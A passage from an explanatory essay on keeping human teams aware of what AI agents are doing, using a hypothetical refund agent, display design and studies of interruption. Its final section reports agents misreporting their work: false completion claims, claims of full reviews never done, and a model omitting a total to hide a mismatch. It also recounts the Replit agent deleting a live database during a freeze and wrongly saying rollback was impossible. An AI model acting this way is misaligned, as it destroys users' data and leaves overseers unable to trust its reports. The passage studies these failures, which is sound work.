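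An agent has no body to watch, so people have to rely on the objects it changes, its messages and whatever the software displays. The table applies Gutwin and Greenberg's elements to the refund agent.

| Element | Question about a colleague | What would answer it for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is anyone there? | Whether a session is running |
| Identity | Who is it? | Which session it is and who started it |
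| Authorship | Who is doing that? | An account of its own, so that its transfers do not appear under Ana's name |
| Action | What are they doing? | The current tool call or a running count |
| Intention | What goal is that part of? | The instruction it is following and the date of that instruction |
| Artifact | What are they working on? | The refund or batch it is moving |
| Location | Where are they working? | Whether it is changing live records or a separate copy |
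| Gaze | Where are they looking? | The records and fields it has just read |
| View | What can they see? | The contents of its context window |
| Reach | What can they change? | Its permissions |
| The past | What happened, when, and who was there? | Marks on the records, logs and the trace |

Where an agent works affects what its team can see. Programmers often give an agent its own copy of the code so that it cannot disturb theirs, but then they see no changes until someone merges the copies. The refund agent could likewise have prepared its 1,200 transfers as a list for Ana to approve. The team could then have stopped mistakes before they affected customers, but nobody would have seen any progress until Ana opened the list.

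An agent also works too fast for people to follow. One that moved 700 refunds between nine and noon averaged almost four a minute. Groupware designers made instantaneous actions easier to notice by animating them, but an animation of every transfer would fall further behind the work, so people need totals and exceptions instead.

An agent's identity becomes unclear when several sessions run under one name. If three sessions of "the refund agent" each handle a share of the customers, Ana could tell one of them about Canada and believe she had told all three.

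The view row would have helped Ana most. People can usually guess what a colleague sees from where that person is sitting, but nothing in the workspace shows what an agent's context window contains. A line on the dashboard could read "Working from: move all 1,200 refunds (Ana, Tuesday 08:55). No later instructions." Anyone who had been at the meeting would know at once that the agent had not received the decision.

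Gutwin and Greenberg left the future out of their framework because software can record what people have done and are doing, but what they will do must be inferred. Agents are a partial exception because many write a plan before they act. Software can display that plan, though the agent may still revise it.

Gutwin and Greenberg also limit their framework to two to five people working at the same time on a surface like a whiteboard or a page layout. A refund job has no such surface, and most of the team is doing something else. They advise designers against supporting every element equally, since information that never changes needs no display and people who work more closely together need more detail. Ana, who is responsible for the job, needs to see batches and instructions, while Ben needs only the state of one customer's refund.

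### Comparing the displays

Agent software mostly uses some combination of six displays. A live cursor shows where the agent is working, and a short status line summarises its progress. An activity feed lists its actions in order, and a plan or task list sets out the steps it intends to take. A diff marks what it has added, removed or altered, and a trace records everything.

| Display | Elements it supplies | What it omits | Attention it takes |
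|---|---|---|---|
| Live cursor | Presence, identity, location, artifact, current action | Whatever happened while nobody watched | Continuous watching |
| Status line | Presence, action, amount done | Which objects, and on whose instruction | A glance |
| Activity feed | Action, authorship, timing | Overall patterns, reasons | Grows with the number of actions |
| Plan or task list | Intention, next steps | Whether finished steps were right | A short read after each revision |
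| Diff | The history of each object | Anything the agent read but did not change | Grows with the size of the change |
| Full trace | Nearly all elements, including what the agent read | Decisions that never reached the agent | Hours, so people mostly search it after a problem |

In the refund job, a status line reading "700 of 1,200 moved" would have corrected Ben's mistake immediately. A feed with one line per transfer would have taken about 23 minutes to read, at two seconds a line, and would not have shown any countries. A diff grouped by country would have needed two lines (Canada 50, other countries 650). But nobody had a reason to group the transfers by country until Tuesday afternoon, so people must be able to regroup the information themselves.

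Gutwin and Greenberg learned something similar from their radar view, a miniature of the whole workspace in a separate window. Early versions were view-only, and people found it hard to act on what they saw there, so Gutwin and Greenberg let them move objects and point at things inside the miniature. This suggests putting controls for pausing an agent or changing its instruction next to the display of its activity.

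They thought that the most promising displays appear inside the workspace, in the same form as the action itself, because people can then see what happened just by looking. But people have to be looking in the right place, so a live cursor works better for one person sharing a page with an agent than for a team with 1,200 records.

Researchers have built more elaborate versions. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions WaitGPT, which draws each filtering and summarising step of a data analysis so that users can find the one to change. It also mentions Sidekick, which uses background cues, summaries and replay to help people keep up with an agent they are not watching. The paper cites evidence that editing an agent's plan and supervising its individual steps can correct errors but increases mental effort.

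### Seeing, predicting and steering

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argued that agents should make their status and intentions obvious, but also behave predictably and accept direction as priorities change. They noted that the most advanced flight computers sometimes left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also described automation that compensates for ice on a wing without any sign to the crew, who may then take over too late or unprepared when it reaches its limit.

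Matthew Johnson and colleagues made observability, predictability and directability the core of coactive design in 2014. The method aims for robots that work less like remote-controlled tools or independent machines and more like interdependent teammates, according to its abstract on the research site CPS-VO. An agent is observable if others can find out its status, knowledge and intentions, predictable if they can count on its behaviour when they plan their own work, and directable if they can change what it does. The requirements apply in both directions, so the agent must also be able to follow and predict the people.

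Meeting one requirement does not guarantee the others. The refund agent was quite predictable, since it would have moved the other 500 refunds exactly as Ana asked, and it was directable, since one message would have redirected it. But it was not observable enough for anyone to realise that it needed that message. Klein, Woods and colleagues also warned that the requirements can conflict, because an agent that adapts more to circumstances may be harder to predict.

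Their account of directability includes policies, which people can set to limit what a system may do. These limits take effect without the system's cooperation. If Ana had blocked transfers for Canadian customers in the payment software, the agent's 150 remaining attempts would have failed, even if its context window contained nothing about the meeting.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of agent transparency that follows Endsley's three levels. The display should show the agent's goals and current actions at the first level, its reasoning at the second, and the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are at the third. For the refund agent, the third level might read "All 1,200 refunds will be with the new provider by 15:00". Anyone who knew the right number was 1,000 would see the problem.

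Later tests partly supported the model. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct simulated unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that recommended plans and was wrong in three of every eight missions. People performed better and trusted the agent more when the display included more of the model's levels, and their workload did not rise. In a route-planning experiment published the same year, Wright and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept an agent's advice uncritically when they had some information about its reasoning, but more likely to do so again when they were given further, ambiguous information. In both experiments, people decided whether to accept a recommendation, so the results apply more directly to approving an agent's plan than to keeping up with work that continues without waiting for a person's decision.

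Putting information on a shared display also does not guarantee that anyone has seen it. Klein, Woods and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large screen. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned him, which made the event common ground between them.

### Designers working beside an agent

There is much less research on displays of what language-model agents are doing. *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (2025) describes giving AI systems awareness of their collaborators as underexplored, and cites earlier work in which people were more engaged when they were aware of an AI system's presence.

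Son and colleagues ran two studies of professional designers. Their agent worked in Figma, a program for drawing web pages and apps, where its steps appeared on the canvas one by one beside a small floating character. In the first study, ten designers each completed a 15-minute task and a 25-minute task with the agent, then gave an interview. All ten said they felt they were working with the agent instead of handing work over and reviewing the result. Five saw, before the agent finished, that it had misunderstood the task, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. One preferred the canvas to written explanations: "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening."

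When the designers joined in, the agent detected changes to the canvas but could not tell its own from theirs, so it sometimes undid their work. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening. In Gutwin and Greenberg's terms, the agent lacked awareness of authorship. Similarly, if Chloe moved the 50 Canadian refunds back by hand, a refund agent that saw only 50 open refunds with the old provider might move them again.

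Son and colleagues therefore built a second version, CLEO, which separates the user's changes from its own and updates its plan when the user's changes conflict with it. Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks and reviewed recordings of their work in an interview on another day. The researchers coded the designers' behaviour in 255 turns, where a turn is everything the agent did in response to one request. A designer could show several kinds of behaviour in one turn.

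| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70% |
| Turned to other work | 69% |
| Edited, copied or took over part of the work | 34% |
| Gave a new instruction | 27% |
| Stopped the agent | 7% |

The designers paid no attention to the agent in 30% of turns and only watched it in another 14%. Designers who did not yet know what the agent could do often watched from start to finish. They held back even when they saw a reason to step in, because they wanted to see how well it would perform. Someone watching an agent may therefore not be ready to correct it. Others watched so that they could finish their own part at the same time as the agent.

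Besides responding to errors, designers also joined in to finish steps that the agent had planned but not started, or to copy a half-finished piece and develop it separately. These actions work only if the agent notices that the step is done or that it should leave the copy alone, so the agent needs to be aware of people's work as much as they need to be aware of its work.

The studies had no control condition, so they cannot show that visible work led to better designs. Each turn was short, with at most ten rounds of reasoning and action, and each designer had a single agent. People would probably watch a smaller share of turns if the agents worked for hours. Design also suits this kind of display because a trained designer can judge a half-finished page at a glance, whereas a refund sent to the wrong provider looks like any other refund.

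### When more people join

When several people share a workspace with an agent, a further difficulty is that everyone has to follow everyone else. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested whether extra collaborators help an agent analyse archaeological data. The same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played the agent and its simulated human collaborators, one instructed to act as a data analyst and another as a researcher. They ran 1,482 sessions on 38 tasks across all conditions.

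The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone, 0.69 with one collaborator, 0.68 with the other, and 0.63 with both, although the three exchanged more messages. In one task, a collaborator asked for broader evidence about when copper use first peaked. The agent did not change its method and placed the peak in the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th.

Kotalwar and colleagues then gave the teams two kinds of support. Before starting, the members wrote a shared record of who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. They also chose which actions would require approval, and from whom. Teams of three scored 0.76 with both kinds of support, compared with 0.69 with a shared record alone and 0.64 with approvals from preset approvers. The combined support raised the number of messages from about 6 to 18 per session.

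The scores have standard errors of about 0.05, so the fall from 0.71 to 0.63 could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is stronger but not conclusive. Simulated collaborators may also behave differently from people, and Kotalwar and colleagues present their results as ideas to test on real teams. The finding suggests that adding experts to a shared workspace may not improve the work.

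One possible reason for the poor teamwork, which the experiment did not test, is that the simulated people had less information than the agent. The agent received a history of everything the team had done, while each simulated person received only the chat and a history of their own actions. They had to learn what the agent had done mainly from its messages or the state of the shared work. A further experiment could compare giving them the agent's history with adding approvals. The shared record would not have filled this gap, because nobody could change it after the work began. In the refund job, a record of that kind written on Tuesday morning would have contained nothing about Canada.

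## When an agent should volunteer information

A display helps only the people who look at it. Ben thought the refund job was finished, so he had no reason to look. People in his position get the information only if someone sends it. Researchers call sending information unasked "push" and supplying it on request "pull". The agent's message "refunds moved" was a push, though a poor one. If Ben had asked how many refunds were left and the agent had answered 500, that would have been a pull.

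Team researchers compare sending and requesting information with the anticipation ratio, the amount of information that members send divided by the amount they request. If replies count as information sent, a team that only answers questions scores 1. Researchers read a high ratio as a sign that members anticipate one another's needs, but the ratio doesn't measure whether the information is useful. If the refund agent had posted one message per transfer and people had asked seven questions, the ratio would have been about 100, but Ben would have had to count 700 messages.

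### A computer pilot in a drone crew

Cooke's group, which treats a team's interaction as its thinking, spent years studying push and pull in crews that fly a simulated drone. A navigator, a pilot and a photographer use text chat to coordinate photographing targets on the ground. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. If a message arrives late, the crew wastes time over the target.

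*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared 30 crews over five missions of up to 40 minutes each. The pilot was a computer agent in ten crews, a novice in ten, and in the other ten an experimenter who followed a script for sending and requesting information at the right time. The Air Force Research Laboratory built the agent from about 2,400 rules in ACT-R, a computer model of how people remember and act, rather than from a language model. The agent handled freely worded messages poorly, so the researchers gave its human teammates templates to follow.

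| Average per crew | Computer agent as pilot | Novice pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |

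The report concludes that crews with the agent pulled more than they pushed. The counts do not quite support this, because those crews sent more status updates than questions, and asked fewer questions than the human crews. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) are more convincing in reporting that human–agent teams both pushed and pulled less than all-human teams. Crews with the agent repeated requests more often than human crews did, which suggests that the first request had failed.

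The counts also show a weakness of the anticipation ratio. In the last mission, average status updates divided by questions came to about 2.6 for the crews with the agent, 2.6 for the novices and 2.0 for the crews with the experienced pilot, which were easily the best. This is only a rough version of the ratio, but it shows that a team can score well because its members have stopped asking questions.

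The crews with the agent did about as well as the novices on the mission score, and the difference between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant. But they were less efficient at each target, and their scores fell between the first mission and the last. In four missions the agent stopped responding, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

The researchers tested team situation awareness with unexpected obstacles, such as a new target in mid-mission. The odds of coping were about four times as high with the experienced pilot as with a novice. Crews with the agent coped less often than crews with a novice, but the difference was not significant. A second measure tracks who tells whom about the obstacle. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) found that human–agent crews scored significantly lower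 on this measure than all-human crews, and attributed this to the agent's lack of anticipation.

That explanation is plausible, and the 2017 analysis also found that pushing information was more closely linked to performance than pulling it. But the agent differed from a human pilot in many ways besides its reluctance to volunteer information, and the experienced pilot both volunteered information and asked for it. The experiments therefore support timely exchange but do not show how much of the benefit comes from pushing. Later crews in the same simulator worked with a pilot that sometimes misunderstood them, and the best of these crews volunteered and requested more information.

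Every target requires the same few facts from the same people, so the need for each message was also known in advance. An agent in an office has to work out who needs which information.

### Training people for such teams

If good information exchange is a habit, people may be able to learn it. The 2016 report suggested that an expert agent could teach it by example, since only the experienced pilot's crews improved their mission scores. *The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* supports this, linking practice with an agent that modelled good information exchange to better communication and performance when equipment failed. Training that stressed the agent's shortcomings seemed instead to keep people's trust steady.

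Early guidance on how to use an agent's help appears to work better than letting people learn at their own pace. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people learned a new logistics task with an AI agent. Those who had early guidance worked with the agent much more robustly than those who learned at their own pace, and they tended to score higher. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated whether people can efficiently learn the teamwork skills that human–agent teams require.

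### A rule for interrupting

An agent needs a way to decide whether a fact is worth someone's attention. A simple rule is that the agent should tell a person something when the chance that they need it and lack it, multiplied by the harm if they act without it, exceeds the harm from interrupting them. İnan and colleagues propose the corresponding rule for when an agent should ask a question.

Suppose the refund agent discovers that the new provider takes five working days to pay a refund, while the old one took two. Ben might promise customers two days. If there is a 0.2 chance that he will do so this afternoon, and correcting the promises would take him 40 minutes, not telling him would take up 8 minutes of his time on average. Reading a message about the change and getting back to work would take him 5 minutes, so the agent should send one.

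The agent also notices that the new provider prints the refund number in a different place on its receipts. The chance that this will cause Ben a problem is only 2%. With the same 40-minute loss, the expected loss from staying silent is 0.8 minutes, so the item can wait for a digest, a single message that collects the day's minor news. An interruption takes 5 minutes, so the break-even chance is 5/40, or 12.5%.

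The 0.2 might be the product of a 40% chance that a customer asks Ben about dates and a 50% chance that he hasn't seen the new terms. If Chloe emailed the terms to everyone that morning, the second figure might fall to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.04 and the expected loss from silence is 1.6 minutes, which is too little to justify interrupting him. If a digest goes out at five o'clock, the agent should count only the chance that Ben needs the fact before then.

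### What makes the rule hard to apply

The 50% and the 10% depend on what Ben knows, which an agent can rarely determine. It may not have access to his inbox, and even if it does, it can't tell what he has read and remembered. Small errors in these estimates can change whether the agent should speak up. If the true chance is 0.1 rather than 0.2, silence loses only 4 minutes on average, and the agent has interrupted him unnecessarily. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* describes agents' ability to anticipate a partner's needs and push information accordingly as not yet fully developed.

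A worse problem is that the agent can apply the rule only to facts it has recognised as worth considering, and it never singled out the 50 Canadian refunds it had moved.

The loss may also fall on someone other than the person interrupted. Suppose that Ben's confusion over receipts would make 30 customers lose ten minutes each and Ben lose 40. The total loss is then 340 minutes, and a 0.02 chance of it is an expected loss of 6.8 minutes, which is more than the interruption would take. An agent that counts only Ben's time would leave the item for the digest. The company, not the agent, should decide how many minutes of Ben's time a customer's minute is worth.

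The number of messages also matters, because people who get many start to skip them. Twelve messages a day that each save Ben 8 minutes on average and take up 5 would gain him 36 minutes if he read them all. If he reads only half, the average saving falls to 4 minutes per message, and the messages are worth sending only if each one he skips distracts him for less than 3 minutes. Ben may also hear from several agents that each apply the rule correctly but don't account for the others' messages.

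One remedy is for the agent to assume that each further interruption takes more of the person's time. If it adds a minute for every message Ben has already had that day, it sends the first three of his 8-minute messages and holds the other nine for the digest. All the agents would need to share one count of his messages for this to work.

### Assistants that interrupt programmers

Researchers have tested unprompted help from language models most closely in programming, partly because an editor records what a person is doing from moment to moment. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), certain events in the editor triggered 398 offers of help from an agent. Programmers made good use of 212 of these offers (53.3%), did not respond to 138 (34.7%) and were disrupted by 48 (12.1%).

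There were thus about 4.4 useful offers for every disruption. If the ignored offers did no harm, unprompted help was worthwhile overall unless a disruption did more than 4.4 times as much harm as a useful offer did good. That is a favourable reading, because it counts an offer as useful if people engaged with it, whether or not they gained from it.

Timing made a large difference. Offers worked well between sub-tasks, except under the rule that triggered an offer after each completed block of code. Blocks end so often that the agent made too many offers, and programmers ignored about half of its signals. The agent also responded to comments in the code, but one participant thought of comments as "little notes for myself" and not as requests.

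Idleness was also a misleading cue, because a programmer who has stopped typing may be stuck or thinking hard. Participants preferred to try solving the problem themselves and then ask for help, rather than have the agent step in.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers for five days. Most said that unprompted suggestions helped them finish tasks faster (66%) and more easily (60%), though these self-reports may not match their actual speed. The study also measured how long developers took to make sense of a suggestion, and they were significantly quicker with unprompted suggestions than with answers they had asked for. Part of this gap may be due to the content rather than who started the exchange, because developers tended to ask when they wanted information, while unprompted suggestions more often contained code they could use at once.

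Developers in the same study generally rejected suggestions that arrived just after they had declined an AI edit. An agent can easily take a refusal to mean the person needs a better suggestion, when the person only wants to be left alone.

Controlled studies of unprompted help in ordinary office work are hard to find, and the programming results may overstate how well it works there. A programming assistant works on the same task as the person, so its interruptions are about what the person is doing. But when Ben is answering customers while the agent moves refunds, a message about refunds takes him away from his replies. His inbox also doesn't mark the end of a sub-task as clearly as saved code does.

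### Waiting to be asked, or speaking up

The argument for agents that speak only when asked is that people know their own situation best. Ben knows when he is busy, what he has already heard and which customer is on the phone, while the agent has to guess all three. Waiting to be asked also limits the disruption from a talkative agent, because each question gets one answer. Many people who work with several agents would probably accept missing some information in return for fewer interruptions.

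The weakness of this argument is that people ask only about things they suspect, and Ben suspected nothing. In explaining its experiment, *Need Help?* (2024) expresses the hope that an assistant offering unprompted help will "surface questions the user has not considered". In the five-day study, one developer singled out some safety suggestions as important, and might never have asked for them.

The evidence favours waiting when a person is concentrating on a task, can tell when they are stuck, and can find the answer whenever they need it. Most progress reports meet these conditions, so an activity feed or status line is enough. The evidence favours volunteering information in closely linked, time-pressed work like the drone task, where one member's next step depends on another's information. It also favours offering suggestions at natural breaks.

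There is less direct evidence on the case that matters most in the refund job, where a person has a false belief and no reason to check it. The case for volunteering information here rests mostly on a good argument, which is that people won't ask for a correction they don't know they need. An agent should volunteer corrections and exceptions, such as a deadline it will miss or a message it now knows to be wrong, and leave routine news for people to look up.

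### When people fail to tell the agent

People also need to volunteer information to the agent. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, studied 30 drone crews in which an experimenter played an AI pilot, following a script that never volunteered information. The two human members still volunteered information to the pilot, and the most went from the navigator to the pilot. After the first mission, the crews faced failures, including a pilot that misunderstood messages. People's trust in the pilot fell, but the navigator volunteered even more information to it. Between the two people, volunteering more information was associated with more trust, although the crews also had more practice by then, and the study could not determine which caused which.

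People evidently can keep an agent informed, even one that they trust less and that volunteers nothing. But the drone task makes this unusually easy, because the pilot obviously needs someone to name a target before it can fly there, and each participant had a checklist. By contrast, an agent that processes refunds needs nothing more from anyone once it has its instruction.

Telling an agent something takes little effort, and the agent won't lose its train of thought as Ben would. Typing the decision might take Ana two minutes. If reversing a wrong batch takes five hours, even a 5% chance that the agent lacks the decision means an average loss of 15 minutes, so she should send it although she is fairly sure the agent already has it. On Tuesday evening she is certain the agent has it, so under the rule she would send nothing. It is still sensible to tell the agent whenever a decision changes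 its job.

The message should also be complete. The instructions for the 2016 experiment told participants to put everything about a target into one message. If a photographer's remark arrived between two halves of the navigator's message, the pilot could apply a height limit to the wrong place. "Canada stays" would leave the refund agent too much to infer. A better message would be "Leave all Canadian refunds with the old provider, and bring back the 50 you have moved," though only someone who had checked the agent's work could write it.

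The agent needs the decision and perhaps the reason, but not the half-hour of discussion, which would only fill its context window. According to Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people often supply missing context by interrupting an agent, but nobody was watching the refund agent that closely. The team would have done better to end the meeting by asking whether any decision affected a running agent and naming one person to tell it.

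## What agents leave out of their reports or get wrong

Much of what a team learns about an agent's work comes from the agent's own short reports. In selective reporting, a report omits or misstates something the reader needs, intentionally or not. The term covers four different cases, all of which could occur in the refund job.

Summarising can remove detail. If a compaction summary keeps only the total of 700, the agent can no longer report which refunds it moved. An agent can also omit a relevant fact because nobody asked for it. Ana asked the agent to move refunds, so its message to Ben may not mention that the new provider takes five working days to pay, even if the agent has read this. An agent can report work as finished or checked when it is not, for example by writing "refunds moved" when 500 remain. It can also hide something that its own trace shows it had noticed. For example,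 the new provider might warn that ten transfers may be duplicates, and the model might note the warning in its reasoning (the working text it writes before it answers) but still report "700 moved, no problems".

Only the hidden warning raises a question of intent, because the trace would show that the model considered the fact and then left it out. The other three cases can happen even if the missing fact had no effect on how the model wrote the message.

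Whatever the cause, Ben accepts a report by acting on it, and his colleagues then build on what he did. If he tells all 1,200 customers that their refunds are with the new provider, Chloe will read his replies on Wednesday, and they will look like a second source for the same mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false claim that passes review may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work reads the report without retracing the actions behind it.

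### How the gaps arise

The harness logs the agent's actions as they happen, but the model writes the report afterwards from whatever is still in its context window. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions, and a model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

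Much of this omission is harmless, since readers don't want a list of every file an agent opened. But the amount a report leaves out is a poor sign of whether something went wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further agents departed from the steps they had announced, the more their reports resembled the announced steps rather than the executed ones. The refund agent might announce that it will compare the two providers' totals after each batch, skip the comparison, and still list it in the report. However, their measure made some correlation between departing from the plan and reporting the plan certain in advance. It compares how well the report's sequence of actions fits the plan and how well it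 fits the log. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the plan can never fit better.

Training may also lead agents to falsely claim that they completed a task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. If graders cannot see which files an agent read, a report that admits gaps may score lower than one that claims full coverage, so training favours the claim. Alternatively, if training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, nothing in training distinguishes doing the work from reporting it. The difference appears only later, on long and tedious tasks where claiming to have done the work is easier than doing it.

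Some evidence supports the first route. OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed these to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reported reducing them by rewarding the model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Yang and colleagues mention a model trained to predict tool outputs that learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judging model without making its predictions more accurate. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes the behaviour they measured, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for current agents.

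Readers also like short reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review, and a small study in which engineers paid less attention as a task went on. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and few people would finish it. But brevity explains omissions better than it explains false claims, because an accurate claim can be nearly as short as a false one. For example, "700 of 1,200 refunds moved" is only three words longer than "refunds moved".

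### Checking reports against the record

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false claim of completion by giving each job two values. The first is 1 if the trace provides evidence that the agent did what the user asked, and 0 if not. The second is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that the agent did it, and 0 if not. The report is unfaithful when the second value is larger than the first. An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both, so its report counts as faithful. On Tuesday the refund agent scores 0 and 1, so its report is unfaithful.

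This definition misses reports that are wrong about something other than completion, so Yang and colleagues checked individual claims. They took one report from each of 435 randomly chosen coding sessions and compared its claims with the preceding conversation and tool records. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more.

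The same paper also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after developers challenged them. In 69% of these claims, the agent overstated what it had achieved. Some of the claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was live and the service healthy, when the health check concerned the previous version. A third tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it belonged to and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plug-in hung at the next attempt to start it.

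Once a developer challenged a claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time (the median was under six minutes). These figures exclude developers who did not notice a false claim, and their losses may be larger.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions recorded up to April 2026 and found 16,118 moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 23% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. Such moments became less frequent during the period, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. This could mean agents' reports improved more slowly than their code, or that developers became quicker to object to reports.

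These three studies are not fully independent because they share data. Yang's and Kraishan's both use SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs, and Tang's uses it in part. Nearly all the SWE-chat model responses that Tang and colleagues analysed came from Anthropic's Claude models, and the sessions date from the first months of 2026. The results describe programmers working in public, mostly with one company's agents.

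Smyth and colleagues tested a wider range of models under controlled conditions. They gave agents a set of files to review, such as the code of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Every file set fitted into every model's context window. Software checked the trace and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what six of the twelve models reported in those runs.

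| Model | Runs that left a file unread | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

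When a review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 mostly didn't mention it, while Claude Fable 5 mostly claimed that the review was complete. The three GPT-5.6 models claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs. More capable models within a family were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that read something from every file missed 32% of the defects, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but their readers could then have somebody finish it.

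The high rates depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large file sets with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found far fewer false claims on small jobs. It gave 14 combinations of model and harness small sets of code with a one-line instruction and a tempting shortcut. In 12 attempts each, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, and the worst two did so twice. This is consistent with false claims becoming common when the work is long, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

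Agents' admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building and improving other agents, compared the final reports of the agents it tested with their traces. Nine reports contradicted the traces, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion did so. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both test cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

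### When the trace shows that the model had registered the problem

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example from the developer's own monitoring. The model was answering a multiple-choice question about a company's balance sheet, and its calculation gave 3,300, which was not among the options. It guessed which option the answer key contained, noted in its reasoning that showing one of the totals would expose the mismatch, and wrote "So I'll omit the detailed current liabilities total." Its answer presented the guessed option as the result of a calculation.

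In another case, while working on a folded-cube puzzle, the model reasoned that the usual answer to such puzzles was B. Its reply to the user explained how the lines on the cube's faces had to meet, an analysis it had never done.

Whether the omission in the balance-sheet answer was deliberate depends on the definition, as it does with awareness. People usually call an omission deliberate when it serves a motive, and the model's reasoning contains a motive that this omission served. That does not show that the model had any experience of deceiving somebody. A longer report or a larger context window would not have helped the team, since the model had the fact and left it out.

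Anthropic reports misleading answers at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. This figure and the 59% in the table measure different things. Anthropic counted only severe cases that an automated monitor caught, and divided them by all monitored responses, many of which describe no long piece of work. Smyth and colleagues looked only at reviews that the model had left incomplete. Both figures can be right, but the 59% is more relevant to a team that delegates long reviews.

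Anthropic also scored the model in about 3,200 simulated sessions, running each of about 1,600 scenarios twice. It found that the model was much better than earlier models at reporting important facts and disclosing careless work. Some pilot users still complained that the model made unsupported claims, occasionally based on data it had made up, and then issued "theatrical retractions". Such retractions also make a report less useful, because the reader has to find the correction inside the apology.

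### The Replit database

The best-known false report by an agent dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and to show him every proposed change first, according to SFist (2025). On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

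According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent then told him that a rollback (restoring an earlier version of the database) was impossible and that it had destroyed all the versions. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

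The public accounts rest mainly on Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and these do not settle which explanation is right. The agent may have lacked information about the rollback function and stated a guess as a fact, or it may have had the information in its trace and hidden it. Either way, if Lemkin had accepted the report, he would have given up data he could recover. Unlike most of the false claims in the studies, this one made the situation look worse than it was.

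Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later admission that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about why the deletion happened, because the model wrote the admission from the conversation in its context window, in reply to an angry user, and an apology is the most likely continuation of such a conversation whatever the cause.
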